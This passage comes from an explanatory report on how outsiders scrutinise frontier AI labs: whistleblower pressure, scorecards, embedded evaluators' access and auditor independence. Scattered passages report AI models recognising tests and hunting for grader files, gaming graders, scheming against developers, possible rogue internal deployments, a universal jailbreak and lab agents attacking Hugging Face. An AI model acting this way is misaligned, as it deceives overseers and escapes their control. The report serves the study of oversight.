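It is harder to credit Coxon with the bills. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says the letter got three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same piece of legislation. Ted Cruz did mention a bill that week that he was writing with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but the bill was older than the letter. Thune told Reuters in July that he had already spent "quite a while" on it. The day after the letter, Bernie Sanders announced that he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but Axios had reported on 3 September, five days before Coxon posted anything, that he was pushing for a ban. Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the bill later that month, and it has not become law.

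The alarm also failed to persuade the people who control the agenda. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions undermine the credibility of those who make them.

The New York City Council moved faster. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October while the council considered several AI bills, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of fines recovered from AI companies. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied. Coxon's appearance clearly followed from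 his letter, but the labs' attendance owed more to the council's subpoena power.

### Did the letter produce the labs' pledges?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four labs backed a slower pace of development on 12 September, four days after the letter. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m. Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Amodei also committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

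The labs had already been moving this way for months, so the order of events doesn't show that Coxon caused the change. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The next day, Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

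The two executives also gave other reasons. According to Ball, Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI systems were helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Berkowitz wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that Amodei's essay "isn't necessarily a direct response" to Coxon.

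Executives have little reason to admit that a former employee pressured them into acting, though, so their explanations don't settle the matter. Until September, the labs had mostly asked the government to act. In the week of the letter, with Congress in an uproar and an election less than two months away, Anthropic made a commitment without waiting for a law. The letter may well have affected when the labs made their pledges and how firm those pledges were, but the breaches and the already growing pressure from Congress would have too. The labs almost certainly did not get the idea of slowing down from the letter.

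The pledge on evaluators has had results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups the same month.

Outsiders will find it much harder to check whether the labs have slowed down than whether xAI kept its promise to publish a document by 10 May. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". To test that, a critic would have to know how fast OpenAI would have gone without the pledge. No public document contains that figure, and even OpenAI could only estimate it.

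Other critics thought the labs should not be setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would agree on limits for everyone. Gomez competes with those labs, so he has an interest in the outcome too.

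### Do scorecards change what labs do?

A scorecard repeatedly compares all the labs, so it can keep up pressure after a scandal has passed. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI. FLI's staff collect evidence from public documents and a voluntary questionnaire for companies. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and FLI combines the grades into an overall mark.

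In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

OpenAI's grade had been D+ in December 2024 and C in July 2025, so it rose twice in a year. The rise is weak evidence of better conduct, because FLI changed the indicators and the panel between editions. A company can also raise its grade by answering the questionnaire or publishing a policy it already had. In July 2025, FLI found that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and attributed the publication to press reports about OpenAI's exit agreements.

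The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, provides better evidence that a scorecard can influence companies. It scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators. The index very probably caused at least some of that disclosure, since the companies released the information as part of the scoring. The average fell to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers also made the criteria more demanding that year. The index also measures only openness, and a lab can be open about poor safety practices.

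Promise trackers do a narrower job, following one commitment at a time. In May 2025, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for publishing its framework. xAI published it three months later. In the meantime, researchers at rival labs had criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, so the tracker was at most one of several sources of pressure.

Trackers also have to watch for small changes in wording. The system card for Opus 4.6 originally described an earlier Anthropic commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models", which matched the original commitment. The word "frontier" could exempt a model that is more capable than Opus 4.5 but no longer counts as frontier. Anthropic listed the change in a public log.

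### Criticism that labs ignored, and criticism that was wrong

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not test the final version properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it accepted that the safeguards might be sound.

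OpenAI released the model anyway. The newsletter's criticism appeared after the release, and AISI had no power to delay it. In 2025, METR published its complaint about o3 when the model came out, and it finished its review of the staff survey more than two months after the release of Opus 4.6. Outside criticism in these cases came too late for the model in question, though it could improve the next document or test.

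Critics also make mistakes. In June 2025, Apple researchers published a paper challenging the labs' claims about models that reason step by step. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that the models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. In one puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers marked the models wrong for not solving those versions. Other readers found the error within days because the puzzles were public. The error removed part of the evidence for the paper's most striking claim but did not invalidate its other experiments.

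Later events also weakened a rival's criticism. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to selling bomb shelters after announcing a bomb. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its own newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic may still have benefited from the publicity, but by then OpenAI was treating the same kind of danger as real.

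## How much access do outside reviewers need?

METR could find the missing survey answer only because Anthropic had given it private information. How much access a reviewer needs depends on the claim. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR spent eleven weeks at the company that late summer and autumn studying the same question.

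### Five levels of access

Anyone can read the August report and pay to use Anthropic's released models. With that access, an outsider can compare the statement with what Anthropic wrote in February, or chart how fast its models' scores have risen on public benchmarks. Some outside testing needs no further access. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR did three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models. But an outsider can't tell from public scores why they rose. The chart would look the same whether Anthropic had bought more chips, hired more researchers or tuned its models to the benchmarks.

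A lab can also let reviewers test a model before its release, or test a version without the usual safeguards. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development. The outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception of overseers, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Removing the safeguards matters most when testing for dangerous knowledge, because reviewers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. To check the speedup claim, reviewers can give an early model real research tasks, and it is more up to date than a released one. But they still can't see how much work Anthropic's researchers give the model, or how much time that saves them.

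Reviewers can check more when they also have private documents and can talk to staff. For the pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of a risk report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. This access let METR compare the August claim with the less confident estimate in the private report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Private documents can show that a lab sounds surer in public than it is in private, but not that its private estimate is right, because the lab wrote them too.

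To check the estimate itself, a reviewer needs the underlying records, such as checkpoints, training data, test results and alerts from systems that monitor AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI and the computing power used for training. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because it had the computing data, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which nobody could have established from public benchmarks.

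The records were not enough to determine how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR guessed perhaps 80%, and called that judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, or 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, which would fit Anthropic's August wording. But the same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the top, and rising index scores are not quite the same as faster research.

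An evaluator embedded in the company can also follow up on what she finds. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might, an impression that a reviewer is unlikely to find in a log.

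An evaluator with a desk at a lab still can't insist that the lab allow a particular check. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for its safety team is the kind of claim such a check would test.

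Two reviews with the same access can also deserve different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit should give its readers. They run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. An evaluator who has an employee's access but relies on data the company chooses to show her falls far short of AAL-4.

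### What tests of the finished model miss

Most outside testing so far has taken place shortly before a model's release, but a lab's own staff use the model earlier, often as an agent that can read code, run experiments and change files. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at this internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out as they work, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

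METR organised its findings into means, motive and opportunity, which cover what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made such a deployment highly robust. A reviewer with only the finished model could study the means and part of the motive. To assess opportunity, the reviewer would also need to know what permissions the company gives its agents and how closely it watches them.

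A company's procedures also affect outside users. A reviewer could have tested Anthropic's models for months without finding the gap in the company's bioweapon filters, because the fault was in where the filters ran. METR reports that outsiders found gaps at both Anthropic and OpenAI when the companies let them test internal safeguards directly.

Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" or reasoned about the grading criteria. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Apollo Research (2026), the evaluator that Hobbhahn runs, warns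 that a model capable of deception could therefore seem harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards.

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of test tasks halfway through training and on 2% at the end. Training may have made the model less inclined to cheat, or it may have taught the model to recognise tests and avoid cheating on them. The finished model scores 2% either way. A reviewer with the checkpoints can see when the cheating fell, whether the model started mentioning tests at the same time, and what the lab had just changed. This won't always show which explanation is right, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR's proposals for assessing alignment include asking whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.

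Apollo Research concedes that outsiders can't feasibly learn as much about a training run as the developer knows. It argues that an outside team can still specialize in studying how models come to scheme against their developers, which no lab needs to do in order to sell products. The team could review sensitive records and publish only its conclusion. But it would have to work with several developers to spread the cost of that expertise, so the plan depends on such reviews becoming normal practice.

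Outside evaluators have often had too little access even for ordinary testing. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists Apollo, METR and CAISI, the US government's testing body, among the evaluators that lack the time and model access to test rigorously.

### The arrangements of 2026

Labs began to offer much deeper access in 2026. After the four-company exercise in the spring, METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research from August to October. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners. Apollo studies scheming, METR tests autonomous abilities and monitoring, Transluce builds tools to understand how AI agents behave, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

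| Arrangement | People and time | Scope | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Risk from AI agents used inside the companies | No approval needed, but a company could leave silently | Companies could remove or anonymise their own non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic (research pace) | About 2.5 full-time posts, eleven weeks | How much AI is speeding up research | METR published its main conclusions | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
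| METR at Anthropic (embedded team) | Six people, announced in October | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
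| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then OpenAI's monitors | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Findings for OpenAI and the public | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

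The right to withdraw without being named is the weakest term in the table. METR offered it to get companies to take part in the spring exercise, and they could use it at any point before approving the release of their private information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw. Readers who see four companies named can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. Fraud researchers face the same problem when they count only the frauds that someone caught.

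METR disclosed other compromises. It needs good relations with the companies, so it objected to redactions only when they mattered a lot. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. Publishing without permission was a real improvement, because earlier contracts had required METR to submit some of its evaluation reports to companies for approval.

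EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators have company equipment and a place to work at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, and how much these matter depends on what they remove, as METR's November assessment showed.

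METR has the right to say whether a lab removed anything and whether its findings depended on what is missing. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust, even though they can't see the evidence. In the spring report, METR noted no further redactions that were important to its conclusions. In the November assessment, a table listed the subjects that METR had studied but couldn't describe, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

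OpenAI's agreements are narrower. METR's first assessment there covers a single reinforcement learning run, though METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR settled on the company's largest run to date, a criterion that at least prevents a lab from choosing its cleanest one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Checking those tests is worthwhile even if Transluce can't examine every model, because a reassuring score on a poor test means little. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

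### What Apollo can publish from conversations

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for Apollo's stay at OpenAI. Does training give models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' controls? Can tests provoke such behaviour? Does it happen when OpenAI's staff use the models? And could anyone detect a model's reasoning if it led towards subversion? For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, flagged behaviour, and researchers who could provide context.

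Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training task accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can look for the task in the training data and, if the task is there, publish the finding. If the data it can access doesn't include the task, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

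This rule is reasonable in some respects, since an engineer might misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal attestation is harder for the company to disown than an informal remark. But it gives OpenAI control over evidence that exists only in its employees' heads. A request for attestation also reveals to the company what Apollo has heard, and in a small team the company may easily guess who said it. Employees detected more corporate frauds than any other group, so a rule that might discourage them from talking to an evaluator has a serious drawback.

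Apollo's right to describe the limits of its own work, which it calls "meta-transparency", partly offsets this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding. Without that right, outsiders might have read a vague final report and blamed Apollo.

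### The September pledges and what followed

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said the team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Both companies also made a looser promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories, according to Anthropic, pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

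Almost any serious contract with an evaluator would satisfy that wording. Employee-level access is a much stricter standard, and OpenAI's pilot doesn't meet it. OpenAI says its assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, far more than outside testers used to get. But OpenAI agrees the scope in advance, whereas an employee responsible for safety could normally look at a second training run without renegotiating her contract.

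Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the Accord, and he accepted that it plausibly does. He was troubled that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's promise, as if the weaker commitment had replaced the stronger one. He hoped the pilot would lead to the full version. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

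OpenAI calls this a first phase, and two months is not long to arrange secure access for four organisations. Anthropic moved faster, but it had already done a year of reviews with METR. OpenAI could still keep the September promise. But the December report that it had narrowed Apollo's access is a bad sign, because a company moving towards employee-level access would probably widen a pilot's scope.

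Amodei compared the embedded evaluators in Anthropic's pledge to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The dropped check on computing power supports that objection. SE Gyges also concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. But METR has since said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, and readers know about the dropped check because METR disclosed it. Evaluators without legal powers can still embarrass a lab, as long as they are free to say what it wouldn't show them.

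### Why labs limit access

Anthropic gives two main reasons for not publishing everything it shows to evaluators. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is hard to dispute, because the public doesn't need to know exactly which questions get past a bioweapon filter.

Sharing secrets with more organisations also creates more places to steal them from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a nonprofit that holds four rival labs' secrets is an attractive target, which is a good argument for requiring evaluators to work on a lab's premises and equipment. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards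 that could protect both sides when evaluators work remotely.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep their test questions private, because a test loses its value if the developer has seen it. A lab that runs an evaluator's tests on its own computers could, in principle, copy them and train its next model to pass. So a lab's security rules have to protect the evaluator as well as the lab.

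Trade secrets are the more contentious reason for withholding evidence. Anthropic said it removed METR's evidence because that evidence could accelerate other developers. A lab that wants the whole industry to slow down has a sincere safety reason to keep such information from its rivals, but a lab that cared only about staying ahead would remove the same passages. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to the removal.

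Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' business and science committee, encountered this limit in late November when he asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, declining to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In the letter, White did not offer to let the committee read the report confidentially, which would have carried much less risk of helping a competitor than publishing it.

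The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a lab's own staff know its systems best. That is true, but it's a reason to let evaluators talk to those staff rather than to restrict evaluators' access.

### From access to evidence

No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged in September. The same day, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposed some, with signatures from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations. The signatories include the senior AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. People from METR and Transluce also signed in a personal capacity, though their employers benefit from better access.

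The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control, and no payment should depend on what they find. Each lab should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them air their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Their access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

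That last condition makes "employee-level" more precise, since a company's employees don't all see the same things. The letter's conditions on redaction are also stricter than current practice. A lab could remove material to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, but only for a limited time. Much of what Anthropic cut from METR's assessment might qualify as intellectual property, but under these conditions it would still have to be released eventually, and Anthropic has given no date.

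Good access terms don't guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that labs have promised. When METR examined the speedup claim, it had internal data and weeks of interviews, but its estimate of the acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

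An evaluator can state in advance what result would count against the lab's claim. Apollo has partly done this by organising its work around four specific claims that its findings could contradict. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second team with the same access as METR could repeat its analysis inside Anthropic, so the company would not have to publish its data.

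## Can reviewers be independent of the labs they review?

A reviewer with full access can still write the report the lab wants. Whether she does depends partly on who chose her, pays her and can replace her. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed all three for about half of a group of factories and left the rest alone.

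### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities to a reformed system for two years.

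| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | One surprise round near the end | 20% of readings, throughout |

An honest audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants in the usual system paid much less, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

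For the re-checks, staff from independent engineering colleges visited the same plants without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers linked auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

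In the usual system, the auditors' reports bore little relation to actual pollution levels. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the re-checks found 59% of plants above it. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking unusual. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were at 75% to 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

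Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. The reform cut that gap to 5.4 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed system. The change therefore came mostly from the auditors' working terms rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme.

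Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. This result is less secure than the one about false reports. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate is also sensitive to extremely high readings at a few plants in the usual system, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were real, because the same plants had bad records.

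The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They expected the parts to depend on each other. A higher fee won't produce honest reports if the plant can still dismiss an auditor who writes one, and an auditor whose work nobody re-checks can take a bribe at little risk. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect of their own, although something else could have changed at the same time.

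The usual system already had most of the safeguards people now propose for AI reviewers. The regulator licensed the auditors, recertified them every two years, limited how many plants each team could audit, and made audit firms give up a client after three years. It could also strike off an auditor for false reporting. False reporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid their auditors and the regulator rarely checked the work.

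In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, but software assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official chooses them.

### Auditors and credit ratings

A similar conflict of interest exists in finance. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who did not. The accounting firm then loses a steady income, and the investors it protected pay it nothing. Auditors' share of detected frauds rose after 2002, when independent directors took over hiring them, but the company they audit still pays them. Three former chairmen of the SEC asked Congress to go further and make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined.

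Credit ratings provide a more direct comparison, because agencies have worked under both payment systems. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors for their ratings, but both later began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared bonds rated by both agencies, and found that Moody's gave higher ratings while it was charging issuers and S&P was still charging investors. After S&P also switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

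Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies that point the same way. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them.

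Xia (2014) found a partial remedy. When an agency paid by investors began to rate a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more informative, apparently because S&P now risked looking foolish. A reviewer who depends on a lab may likewise be more careful if critics who don't depend on it are examining the same model. But those critics would need enough access to form their own view.

### How a reviewer can depend on a lab

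Fees are the most obvious form of dependence, and some AI reviewers avoid them. METR, for example, worked unpaid on Claude Mythos 5.2. But testing a frontier model requires a lot of computing, which labs often supply free. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

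OpenAI's credits for that one inquiry were a large gift for a small organisation. They were worth nearly as much as a full-time employee for a year, judging by the budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI labs. AVERI wants to raise $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. METR also did the work with a model from the family involved in the attack. A model might overlook or play down misbehaviour by a closely related model, so using a rival lab's model for part of such an inquiry would be a sensible check.

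A lab can also decide whether to invite a reviewer back. METR has said it could lose access by criticising redactions. If an evaluator's reputation depends on its access to labs, losing that access would damage its reputation as well as end a project.

Conflicts of interest over jobs are harder to police. Labs and evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists, and a reviewer who hopes to join a lab may not want to embarrass it. Hiring reviewers from labs also has benefits, since former employees know where to look. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for cooling-off periods when people move between labs and auditors in either direction, and for auditors to disclose all their financial relationships. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors also cover conflict disclosures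 and cooling-off periods.

Donations can make a reviewer less dependent on labs, but donors have interests of their own. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, according to Fortune (2026). Its donors include Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on AI verification, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain if insurers began to demand audits. Another is Coefficient Giving, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Current and former lab employees have also donated. Brundage says they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but many of them probably also hold shares in the labs, so the amount they can give rises and falls with the value of the companies AVERI wants audited.

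Some evaluators also sell or promote products. Transluce has a tool called Docent for analysing how AI agents behave, and Apollo Research promotes one called Watcher. AI developers are potential customers for such tools, so an evaluator with a product to sell has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if no lab has bought it yet.

A subtler problem is that Apollo may have to judge methods it helped to refine, which financial auditors call a self-review threat. Apollo and OpenAI earlier tested training methods that OpenAI had designed to stop models from scheming against their developers, and Apollo's current assessment covers OpenAI's training. However, the joint work also produced findings that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. As training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for or what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted.

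The evaluators' own rules cover only part of this. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter says labs should not own or govern their embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, but it does not define "significant". Its list of minimum conditions omits free computing, donors and future jobs, though the letter does ask evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest in general. It gives a standard called AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms, and cites work by METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early uses of that standard. Transluce also publishes its own policy on independence.

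### Reviewing or contracting?

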